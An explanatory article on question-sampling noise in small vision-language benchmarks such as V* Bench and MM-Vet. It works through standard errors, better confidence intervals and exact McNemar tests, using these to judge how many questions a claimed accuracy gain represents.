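# Small test sets in vision-language AI: how many questions a claimed accuracy gain needs

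## Vision-language benchmarks and how few questions they contain

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a street photograph, ask what colour the cyclist's helmet is, and get the answer "red". Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of images, questions and reference answers. A model's accuracy is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Many well-known vision-language benchmarks hold only a few dozen to a few hundred questions, so a published gain of two or three percentage points can reflect only a few more correct answers. If the makers had picked other questions of the same kind, the scores would have been somewhat different. This variation is called question-sampling noise, and on a small benchmark it can be as large as the gains that papers report.

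*Guided Visual Search as a Core Mechanism in Multimodal LLMs* (Wu and Xie, 2023) introduced V* Bench, a test of finding small details in large photographs. It has 191 images, each with one question. In 115 questions the model has to name an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and in the other 76 it has to say how two objects are positioned relative to each other. Wu and Xie's own system scored 75.39% (144 correct answers), GPT-4V, a leading commercial model at the time, scored 54.97% (105), and people scored 98.95% (189). The two decimals overstate the precision, because on a single pass through the test the next possible score above 75.39% is 75.92%. Each question has only two or four options, so random guessing earns 36% and the usable range is about 64 points.

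### Points and per cent

A rise from 80% to 84% is a gain of four percentage points. It is also a 5 per cent increase in accuracy (4 divided by 80) and a 20 per cent cut in errors (from 20 wrong answers in a hundred to 16). All three descriptions are correct, and papers often write the first with the sign of the second. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, trained a model to zoom into very large photographs, and their results table gives a rise on V* Bench from 83.8% to 92.0% as "+8.2%". That is 8.2 points, or 9.8 per cent. The two figures are close only because the starting score was high. On the authors' own ViRA-Bench, the same table gives a rise from 21.1% to 38.7% as "+17.6%", although accuracy had grown by 83 per cent. (In their running text they do write "points".)

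Percentage points are the more convenient unit because they convert directly into questions. On a benchmark of n questions, a gain of g points equals g × n/100 questions, so the 8.2 points on V* Bench are about 16 questions.

### How large the sets are

Several other vision-language benchmarks are about as small as V* Bench, or smaller. *MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has 218 open-ended questions that require several skills at once, such as reading a price tag and then doing the sum. LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), has 60 questions about 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches. MMHal-Bench, from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), has 96 image-question pairs for detecting hallucinations, meaning claims about things that the image does not contain. ViEBench, from *Beyond Accuracy*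 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 200 multiple-choice questions, half on perception and half on reasoning. The smallest of these sets, from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), has 50 medical scans, each with one correct diagnosis.

A large benchmark can also have small parts. *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 2,374 yes-or-no questions, two per image, divided among 14 subtasks, eight of which have 40 or 60 questions each. The last two rows of the table show large sets for contrast, with sizes taken from *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (Nikitha SR, 2025). All the other counts come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

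| Benchmark | Source of the count | Questions | Value of one question (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME: text reading, calculation, translation, code (each) | Fu and colleagues | 40 | 2.50 |
| Radiology's Last Exam | Datta and colleagues | 50 | 2.00 |
| MME: existence, count, position, colour (each) | Fu and colleagues | 60 | 1.67 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | Liu and colleagues | 60 | 1.67 |
| V* Bench, spatial part | Wu and Xie | 76 | 1.32 |
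| MMHal-Bench | *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* | 96 | 1.04 |
| ViEBench, each half | Li and colleagues | 100 | 1.00 |
| V* Bench, attribute part | Wu and Xie | 115 | 0.87 |
| MME: commonsense reasoning | Fu and colleagues | 140 | 0.71 |
| V* Bench, whole | Wu and Xie | 191 | 0.52 |
| ViEBench, whole | Li and colleagues | 200 | 0.50 |
| MM-Vet | Yu and colleagues | 218 | 0.46 |
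| GQA | SR | 12,578 | 0.008 |
| SEED-Bench | SR | 14,233 | 0.007 |

Graders can give partial credit on MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench, MMHal-Bench and Radiology's Last Exam, so scores can change by less than the whole-question weight in the last column.

Such coarse steps produce ties on MME's leaderboard for "existence", the subtask on whether an object is in the picture. Fu and colleagues score each subtask out of 200, by adding the percentage of correct answers to the percentage of images on which the model got both questions right. Five models share first place with 195 points, each with one wrong answer out of 60, and another five share the next place with 190, each with two wrong. On the perception half of ViEBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 74% and the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73%, a difference of one question, which is too small to show that the smaller model is better at perception.

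### Why the sets are small

Test sets are small mainly because good questions are expensive to produce. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) observes that evaluation is moving towards specialised tasks with high-quality labels, which leaves tens to hundreds of examples per task. Its examples are text-only, but vision-language benchmarks face similar costs. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and attorneys reviewed, cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. In radiology, experts spend time choosing cases as well as labelling them. For Radiology's Last Exam, two board-certified radiologists reviewed every scan their colleagues submitted and kept only those with a single, unambiguous diagnosis. Four radiologists and four trainees then read all 50 as a human baseline. Testing five AI models three times each through their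 public chat pages produced 750 more answers to collect and grade.

Hard images are also rare, and someone has to find them. Wu and Xie had people select the photographs and write the questions so that a model could not easily guess the answer without locating the object. For ViEBench, annotators drew a box around the smallest piece of evidence needed to answer each question, and a second team checked every item, repairing or discarding the doubtful ones. Lin and colleagues provide an unusually direct comparison of manual and automated work. They used an image editor to swap small objects in existing photographs, and made 762 test sets of three images each. To make the same kind of test without editing traces, they took new photographs, physically exchanging the object between shots, and produced 78 sets.

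Authors also often split a total score into sub-scores to show what a model is good at, but each sub-score rests on only a fraction of the questions. Datta and colleagues state that their subgroups are too small for reliable inference, yet they also write that the AI models "performed best on MRI cases". There were only 13 MRI cases, so each one shifted accuracy by 7.7 percentage points. Even synthetic benchmarks can have small subsets, although a program can easily generate more images. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (Helm and Gurevych, 2026) divides 3,600 generated images of muffins and chihuahuas into 36 splits of 100.

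Sub-scores can also distort a total. MME's overall perception score is the sum of its subtask scores, so each of the 40 text-reading questions counts ten times as much as each of the 400 landmark questions.

### Small sets in the claims of 2025 and 2026

V* Bench, a test set from 2023, was still in use in April 2025, when OpenAI's *Thinking with images* reported 95.7% on it, "largely solving the benchmark". That score means about eight wrong answers, compared with two for people, so any later gain up to human performance amounts to at most about six questions.

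Researchers still use V* Bench to rank models. In November 2026 Lin and colleagues described their smaller model, ViRA-9B, as the most accurate open model of its size on all ten benchmarks they tested. On V* Bench it scored 96.2%, averaged over three runs, against 94.8% for the runner-up, a lead of fewer than three questions. Their own ablations, in which they retrained the model with other methods, show that a lead of that size is weak evidence of a better model. One alternative method, ConsistRoll, scored ten points lower than their chosen method on ViRA-Bench but beat it on V* Bench, with 97.9%. The paper has stronger evidence from ViRA-Bench, which contains 762 sets and on which ViRA-9B leads the next open model of its size by 19 points.

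Helm and Gurevych wrote in September 2026 that the stronger version of their training method outperforms all baselines. On V* Bench it scored 89.01%, against 87.96% for the best alternatives they trained themselves, a difference of 170 correct answers to 168. Mini-o3, an earlier zooming model from another team, scored 88.20% in its own paper but 86.91% when Helm and Gurevych ran it. They base their overall ranking on a plain average over four datasets, so one V* Bench question moves the overall score by 0.13 points, compared with an overall lead of 0.85 points.

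Some reported changes are much larger. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) reports a gain of 7.9 points, or 15 questions, on V* Bench among its main results. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) uses a rise from 71.9% to 83.3%, about 22 questions, as evidence that a model trained to zoom also got better at answering without zooming. LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 questions, is also still used, for example in *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) and *Beyond Logits* (2026).

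Researchers know that small test sets are a problem, but they tend to mention it when a result goes against them. Wu and Xie found that adding visual search to their model lowered its score by 2.7 points on MM-Vet and 3.5 on LLaVA-Bench, and they suggested that the small scale of these benchmarks might be part of the reason. MM-Vet has more questions than V* Bench, where they reported a gain of 30 points, although that gain amounted to 58 questions and was too large to be explained by the benchmark's small size. The makers of MM-Vet later enlarged their set. *MM-Vet v2* (2024) still names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best model, with a score of 71.8 against 71.0 for GPT-4o, a margin that would be less than two full answers on the original 218 questions.

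### The statistical terms, with one coin

It takes statistics to judge whether a lead of two questions, or of fifteen, is more than luck, and a coin example is enough to introduce the terms. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours one side, tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect, here that the coin is fair. The *p-value* is the chance, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 tosses 2.1% of the time, and 15 or more tails equally often, so the p-value is 4.1%. This is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are.

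The *significance level* is a threshold, usually 5%, that the tester sets before the first toss. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below it. Fifteen heads would lead to rejection, but 14 heads, with a p-value of 11.5%, would not. Some fair coins will still land heads 15 times, and a tester who declares such a coin biased has produced a *false positive*. With a significance level of 5%, the tester accepts this mistake for up to one fair coin in twenty.

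The best estimate of the coin's share of heads is 75%. A *confidence interval* adds a range to that estimate, and a standard method gives a 95% interval of 51% to 91%. The 95% means that if many people repeated the experiment and each built an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread it as the probability that the true value lies inside one particular interval. The interval here excludes 50%, which is consistent with the test's result that the coin is probably not fair. But it spans 40 points, so we learn very little from 20 tosses about how biased the coin is.

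*Power* is the chance that a test finds a real difference of a given size. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, it will reach the required 15 heads in 20 tosses only 42% of the time, so the test will miss this large bias more often than not. With 100 tosses, the power rises to 98%. A failure to find a difference therefore means little unless we know the test's power.

Answering a benchmark question is like tossing a coin, with a correct answer counting as heads. When a paper claims that one model beats another, the null hypothesis is that the two are equally accurate on questions like those in the benchmark.

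### A model's confidence in its answers

In this literature, "uncertainty" can also mean how unsure a model is of its own answers. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 16 vision-language models. For each question, it built a shortlist of options from the probabilities the model assigned to them, long enough that across many questions at least 90% of the lists should contain the right answer. A model that is justifiably confident needs only short lists. With one way of building them, Llama 4 Scout needed 1.3 options on average for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 7.2 for the much harder MMMU-Pro.

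These numbers describe how the model handles individual questions. They do not measure how much its 83.4% accuracy on ScienceQA would change if the benchmark had contained other questions. Even if a model answers every question on a 50-question test with high confidence, its score is still a rough estimate. In August 2025, Datta and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other models on Radiology's Last Exam, using a prompt that forbade any expression of uncertainty. GPT-5 gave its diagnoses without expressing doubt and scored 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 42%.

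## The uncertainty of one score

An error bar on a benchmark score only makes sense if the questions could have been different. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) states the usual assumption that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The model's benchmark score is then an estimate of its average accuracy over that whole population. For V* Bench, the population would be all the questions about small details in large photographs that Wu and Xie might have written, and the sample is the 191 they wrote.

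Miller splits the score on each question into two parts. The first is the model's average score over infinitely many attempts at the question, which is high for easy questions and low for hard ones. The second is the random difference between that average and the score of a single answer. When a model answers each question once, the usual error bar accounts for both parts.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, describes the aim as measuring a skill apart from the "luck of the draw". Conclusions from one benchmark should generally still hold on a new one with the same mix of difficulty.

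### The objection that a benchmark is a fixed set

Everyone who tests on V* Bench uses the same 191 questions. If a model gets 183 of them right, its accuracy on those questions is known exactly, but the score still has sampling error as an estimate of the model's accuracy on similar questions.

A formula from survey statistics makes this argument precise. When a sample of n units comes from a finite population of N, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N). Sampling half the population cuts the standard error by 29%, and sampling three quarters cuts it by half (Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues, 2020, *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*). The standard error is zero when the sample is the entire population, which is what the objection assumes by setting N at 191.

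*Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman, 2001) describes a case in which it is reasonable to treat the people studied as the whole population. A researcher wants to know what share of the women in a shelter would like a restraining order. If the purpose is to plan for the women who live there now, they are the whole population, and there is nothing to infer. But the researcher can then conclude nothing about future residents or other shelters.

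The objection is also correct for a benchmark if the claim is only that a model answered 183 of these particular questions correctly. But researchers cite V* Bench as evidence that a model is good at finding small details, which is a claim about photographs outside the set. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, points out that people almost never care about the particular items. The supply of possible photographs is practically unlimited, so N is enormous for a claim about ability, and the correction has almost no effect.

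Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report published by NIST, the US standards agency. They call performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to them "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 language models on three text benchmarks. They note that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, the interval for benchmark accuracy would have zero width. An author may report either quantity, but one who leaves out the error bar because the question set is fixed cannot also make a claim about the model's ability beyond those questions.

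### What hand-picking does to the interval

A harder objection is that people chose the questions by hand instead of drawing them at random. Berk and Freedman argue that researchers in this position often invent a population to fit their sample, and that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

Jo and Wilson (2025) offer a partial defence in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* They argue that a benchmark's makers implicitly define the population through their choices, and that the questions count as independent draws from that population. Berk and Freedman criticise this kind of definition as circular, but the circularity seems less damaging for a benchmark than for a shelter, because the same people with the same instructions could write another 191 questions. The interval estimates the average score over many such sets, not the score on photographs that users will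 upload.

Hand-picking questions can harm the interval in several ways, most obviously through bias. Wu and Xie wanted questions that were hard for a model to guess, and ViEBench excludes doubtful items. Both choices are sensible, but either can make the set harder or easier than ordinary photographs. The standard error measures scatter and does not include this shift, so adding more questions of the same kind narrows the interval without correcting the bias. Suppose that hand-picking lowers accuracy by five points compared with the photographs a reader cares about, and that accuracy is around 80%. With 50 questions, a nominal 95% interval is so wide that it still contains the reader's value about 86% of the time. With 1,000 questions, it does so about 2% of the time.

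The second problem is dependence. A question writer who has found one good trick will probably use it again, and the second question then adds less information than a fresh one would. Berk and Freedman simulated a similar process with a probation officer who cites offenders for violations. After a citation, the next offender has a 50% chance of being cited, and otherwise 10%. For 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but the correct value is 5.8. In a second version, the officer compares each offender with one of the previous four. The correct value rises to 6.2 points, while the correlation between neighbouring cases falls to about 0.12, so an analyst would hardly notice it. (Questions that share an image cause a more visible form of dependence, which a later section covers.)

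Hand-picking can also make the interval too wide. Setting a quota for each type of question, as ViEBench does with its two halves of 100, leaves less to chance. Hirschauer and colleagues explain that such stratified samples have a smaller standard error than the simple formula gives. The reduction is usually small. If a model scores 85% on one half and 65% on the other, the standard error falls by less than 3 per cent.

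The wording of the questions also biases the score. On eight text-only tasks, Jo and Wilson compared seven small open models' scores on the original wording with their average scores over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically higher or lower accuracy, by up to 15 points. They found the bias in GPT-4.1 too. Ordinary error bars don't account for this bias, because each question appears in only one wording and the same people wrote all the questions.

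For a hand-picked set, the interval is best read as a minimum. The true uncertainty about the ability is usually larger, but how much larger can't be calculated from the scores alone.

### The standard error

Let p be the model's accuracy over the whole population. A question drawn at random scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p. Its squared distance from that average is (1 − p)² if the answer is correct and p² if it is wrong. The average squared distance, called the variance, is therefore

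p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent questions add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance n·p(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

It does not matter that some questions are harder than others, because p already averages over easy and hard ones.

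Because p is unknown, researchers usually substitute the measured score. The central limit theorem states that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The usual 95% interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and this distance is its half-width. For a score of 90% on 191 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/191), or 2.2 points, and the half-width is 4.3 points.

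| Questions | Half-width at 50% (points) | at 80% | at 90% | at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.9 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 191 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Precision is expensive: halving the half-width takes four times as many questions. Even at 95% accuracy, a V* Bench score is uncertain by about three points, or six questions, in each direction. (These half-widths are for one score. A gap between two models needs its own test, which is usually more precise when both answered the same questions.)

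The formula holds only if every answer is marked either right or wrong, but MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench allow partial credit. For such scores, Miller gives a more general formula, which divides the variance of the individual question scores by n and takes the square root. Using p(1 − p) instead makes the interval too wide. If every answer earned exactly half credit, for example, the scores would not vary at all, but p(1 − p) would be at its maximum. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the right-or-wrong formula to fractional scores.

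### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

Three entries in the table give intervals that extend above 100%, which no score can reach. They are the entry for 90% on 30 questions, where the margin is 10.7 points, and the entries for 95% on 30 and 50 questions. On any set of 14 or more questions, the interval extends above 100% whenever the model gets one, two or three answers wrong. If it gets none wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition.

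These problems come from a more general fault. The formula calculates the standard error from the score, so a lucky score distorts both the centre of the interval and its width. If a model with a true accuracy of 95% gets 98 of 100 questions right, its score is three points too high. The standard error is also too small, at 1.4 points instead of 2.2, and the interval runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, missing the true value. A model this good gets 98 or more right about 12% of the time. An unlucky score does less harm because it makes the interval wider. Overall, the supposed 95% interval contains this model's true accuracy only 88% of the time. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, also tested on 100 questions, it does so 94% of the time. The formula therefore fails mainly for high scores, which are now common on V* Bench.

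Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. A computer draws n questions at random from the benchmark's n, allowing repeats, and computes the score on this new set. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, where the formula already works. The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small sets either. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every redrawn set also scores 100%, so the interval again has no width.

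### The simulations of Bowyer and colleagues

To measure how often each kind of interval fails, Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated test results. They then built intervals by several methods and calculated each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true accuracy. Repeating the simulation five times with new random numbers changed the coverage by about a tenth of a percentage point.

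With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Their coverage was worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, with 10,000 redraws per interval, also fell well short of 95% coverage. Both methods produced wider intervals than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to 95% coverage at all four test-set sizes.

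The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is an average over all accuracies. The calculation above, which gave 88% coverage at a true accuracy of 95%, suggests that the shortfall is considerably larger for strong models on easy benchmarks. The authors' comparison also favours the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that this method assumes. To address this, they ran further simulations with other distributions.

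### Three better intervals

In what follows, k is the number of correct answers out of n.

The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal approximation but does not take the standard error from the score. For each possible true accuracy, it uses the standard error that a model of that accuracy would have, and it keeps the accuracies that lie within 1.96 of those standard errors from the measured score. This leads to a quadratic equation, whose solution for a 95% interval is

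(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

The interval is centred on the score the model would have with about two more correct answers and two more wrong ones. This pulls extreme scores towards 50% and keeps the interval between 0% and 100%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact coin-toss probabilities. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of getting k or more answers right, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which the chance of k or fewer is 2.5%. Both come from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies, the interval runs

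from B(0.025; k, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

The upper limit is 100% if every answer is correct, and the lower limit is 0% if every answer is wrong. The interval of 51% to 91% for 15 heads in 20 coin tosses was of this type.

The *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each accuracy is before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible, the distribution after the test (the posterior) is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The interval runs

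from B(0.025; k + 1, n − k + 1) to B(0.975; k + 1, n − k + 1)

Anyone who accepts the prior can say that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy, a claim that a confidence interval does not support.

A perfect score on 20 questions shows the difference most clearly. The Wilson lower limit is 20/23.84, or 83.9%. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is the accuracy whose twentieth power is 0.025, which is 83.2%. A model with that accuracy would get all 20 questions right one time in 40. The Bayesian lower limit uses the twenty-first power instead and is 83.9%. The last column of the table is close to the 95.7% that OpenAI reported on V* Bench.

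| 95% interval | 20 of 20 correct | 18 of 20 correct | 183 of 191 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% | 76.9% to 103.1% | 93.0% to 98.7% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 92.0% to 97.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 68.3% to 98.8% | 91.9% to 98.2% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 69.6% to 97.0% | 92.0% to 97.8% |

The Bayesian interval in the first column excludes 100%, even though the model made no mistakes, because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. An interval of the most probable accuracies would run from 86.7% to 100%.

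Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice. Clopper-Pearson is still defensible when a guarantee matters, because its coverage never falls below 95% if the questions are independent. Wilson's coverage is about 95% only on average. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, Wilson's coverage is 92% and Clopper-Pearson's is 98%. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes both intervals, so convenience is not a reason to use the usual formula instead.

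### Priors and the question of a cut-off

A common criticism of Bayesian intervals is that the result depends on the choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues reply that they chose a uniform prior so that the benchmark results alone would determine the interval. This prior shifts the posterior mean as much as one extra correct answer and one extra wrong one would. For 183 correct out of 191, that moves the estimate from 95.8% to 95.3%. A prior based on knowledge of earlier models could make the interval narrower, but they warn that such knowledge is often missing or unreliable, and that a poorly justified prior can introduce bias.

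They also tested what happens when the uniform prior is wrong. In these simulations the true accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, while the method still assumed they were spread evenly. On very small sets the Bayesian intervals became too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and this improved quickly with more questions. Their coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual formula.

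Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual formula is good enough for large benchmarks, but they decline to name a size at which it becomes reliable. They chose the words "fewer than a few hundred" for their title to avoid suggesting a sharp boundary. The coverage figures above support this choice, since 100 questions are nearly enough for a model at 50% accuracy and clearly too few for one at 95%.

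In practice no cut-off is needed, because the better intervals work as well as the usual formula on large sets. For 800 correct answers out of 1,000, the usual formula gives 77.5% to 82.5% and the Wilson formula gives 77.4% to 82.4%.

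## Testing whether one model beats another on the same questions

Two models tested on V* Bench answer the same 191 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, both scores go up, and most of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired test takes advantage of this by comparing the models question by question, so it needs a record of which questions each model got right.

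### The two-by-two table

Each question falls into one of four groups, depending on which models answered it correctly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a paper on correcting the formal problem statements that language models write, illustrates this with an invented comparison of two methods on 20 tasks:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 7 | 8 |
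| A wrong | 1 | 4 |

A solved 15 of the 20 tasks and B solved 8, a gap of 35 percentage points. Both models solved seven of the tasks and neither solved four, so these 11 don't affect it. The gap comes entirely from the nine discordant tasks, which only one model solved. A won eight of these and lost one. With w wins and l losses on n tasks, the gap is (w − l)/n.

Questions that both models get right count towards both accuracies, so A and B are equally accurate over the whole population of questions only if A alone is right as often as B alone. Under the null hypothesis of equal accuracy, for each discordant question (one that only one model gets right), the correct model is equally likely to be A or B.

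The other 11 tasks, where the two methods tied, don't show which method is better, but they do affect the size of the gap. Eight wins and one loss make a gap of 35 points on 20 questions and 3.7 points on 191, with the same p-value.

### The exact McNemar test

The standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, and its exact version needs only the coin-toss probabilities. For eight wins and one loss, it works as follows:

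1. Nine fair tosses can fall in 2⁹ = 512 equally likely ways.
2. One of these has no losses and nine have exactly one loss, so ten are at least as favourable to A as the observed result. Their probability is 10/512, or 2.0%.
3. A result equally lopsided in favour of B would also have counted as a difference, so the tester doubles this figure. The p-value is 3.9%.

In general, let m be the number of discordant questions, let l be the smaller of the two counts, and let C(m, i) be the number of ways to choose i questions out of m. Then

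p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, l)] / 2^m

and p is 1 if wins and losses are equal.

### The six-question floor

The best possible result for A is w wins and no losses, which gives p = 2/2^w. Five wins give p = 0.0625 and six give p = 0.031. Any losses raise the number of wins required, so a lead of fewer than six questions can never be significant at the 5% level in the two-sided exact test. A six-question lead is 20 percentage points on a 30-question benchmark, 12 on a 50-question benchmark and 3.1 on V* Bench.

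| Losses | Wins needed | p | Lead in questions | Lead on 50 questions (points) | Lead on 191 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 6 | 12 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 | 7 | 14 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.039 | 8 | 16 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.035 | 9 | 18 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.049 | 9 | 18 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.041 | 10 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.035 | 13 | 26 | 6.8 |

As a rule of thumb, for one model's lead over another to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the number of extra questions it answers correctly has to be about one more than twice the square root of the number of discordant questions, which are those that only one of the two models answers correctly.

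The floor settles some of the claims in the first section. Helm and Gurevych's method led its best retrained alternatives on V* Bench by two questions, and a lead that small can't be significant, whichever questions each model got right. A new model that matched the human score of 189 correct answers would be significantly ahead of OpenAI's 183 only if it also got all of those 183 questions right.

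The minimum number of wins needed for significance depends on the version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated false-positive rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test, run at the 5% level, produced false positives only 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%. Its rate is this low because p-values on small counts move in large steps, such as from 0.0625 for five wins and no losses to 0.031 for six. Fagerland and colleagues prefer the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact result observed. For five wins and no losses, that gives 0.0625 − 0.031 = 0.031, so five wins are enough instead of six. The mid-p test never exceeded a 5% false-positive rate in their scenarios, although it has no general guarantee.

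The older approximate version divides w − l by √(w + l) and compares the result with 1.96. Even four wins and no losses are enough to pass, since they give 2.0. This version's false-positive rate was above 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%.

Fagerland and colleagues advise against reporting the exact test at all. That seems too strict for benchmark claims, because authors usually have several other chances to get a lucky result (covered in a later section), and a guaranteed limit on false positives is worth some lost power. Either version of the test is defensible if the authors choose it before seeing the results.

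Choosing a version of the test after seeing the results can change the conclusion even on a large benchmark. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two language models on HellaSwag, a text benchmark with 10,042 questions. One model had 295 wins and 249 losses, for a lead of 0.46 percentage points. The approximate and mid-p versions give p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, while the exact version gives p = 0.054.

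A one-sided test, which looks only for a gain by A, skips the doubling and lowers the floor to five. It is legitimate if the authors decided beforehand to test only for a gain, but readers can rarely check this.

### The standard error of the gap

A p-value does not show how large a gain is, so an interval on the gap is needed as well. Score each question +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap, (w − l)/n, and the average of their squares is (w + l)/n. Their variance is the second figure minus the square of the first. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the paired standard error:

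SE = √(w + l − (w − l)²/n) / n

The usual 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 of these. Miller gives an equivalent formula in terms of the two models' separate standard errors and the correlation r between their answers:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

The correlation is 1 if the models get exactly the same questions right, 0 if their results are unrelated, and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. It is usually positive, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. If the two separate standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's own worked example puts this reduction at a third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

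Kotawala's data for MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with 12,032 questions, show how much the correlation matters. The second-ranked model led the third by 1.73 points, with 284 wins, 76 losses and a correlation of 0.93. The fifth led the sixth by 1.88 points, with 1,680 wins, 1,454 losses and a correlation of 0.45. By the formula above, the standard errors are 0.16 and 0.46 points, so the evidence for a real difference is much stronger for the first pair, even though its gap is slightly smaller.

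The same approach works for benchmarks with partial credit, such as MM-Vet, using the difference between the two models' scores on each question instead of wins and losses. The average of these differences is the gap, and their variance divided by n gives the squared standard error. A *permutation test* gives a p-value by flipping the sign of each difference at random many times and counting how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this is the exact McNemar test.

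### When a paper gives only two accuracies

Most papers publish only total scores, so readers can't tell how many questions are discordant. Suppose model A gets 172 of the 191 V* Bench questions right (90.1%) and model B gets 164 (85.9%). A leads by eight questions, but the number of discordant questions could be anywhere from 8, if A gets everything right that B does, to 46, if the two models never fail on the same question.

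| | All of A's errors shared | No errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 164 | 145 |
| Both wrong | 19 | 0 |
| Only A right (wins) | 8 | 27 |
| Only B right (losses) | 0 | 19 |
| Exact p-value | 0.008 | 0.30 |
| Correlation | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Standard error of the gap (points) | 1.4 | 3.5 |

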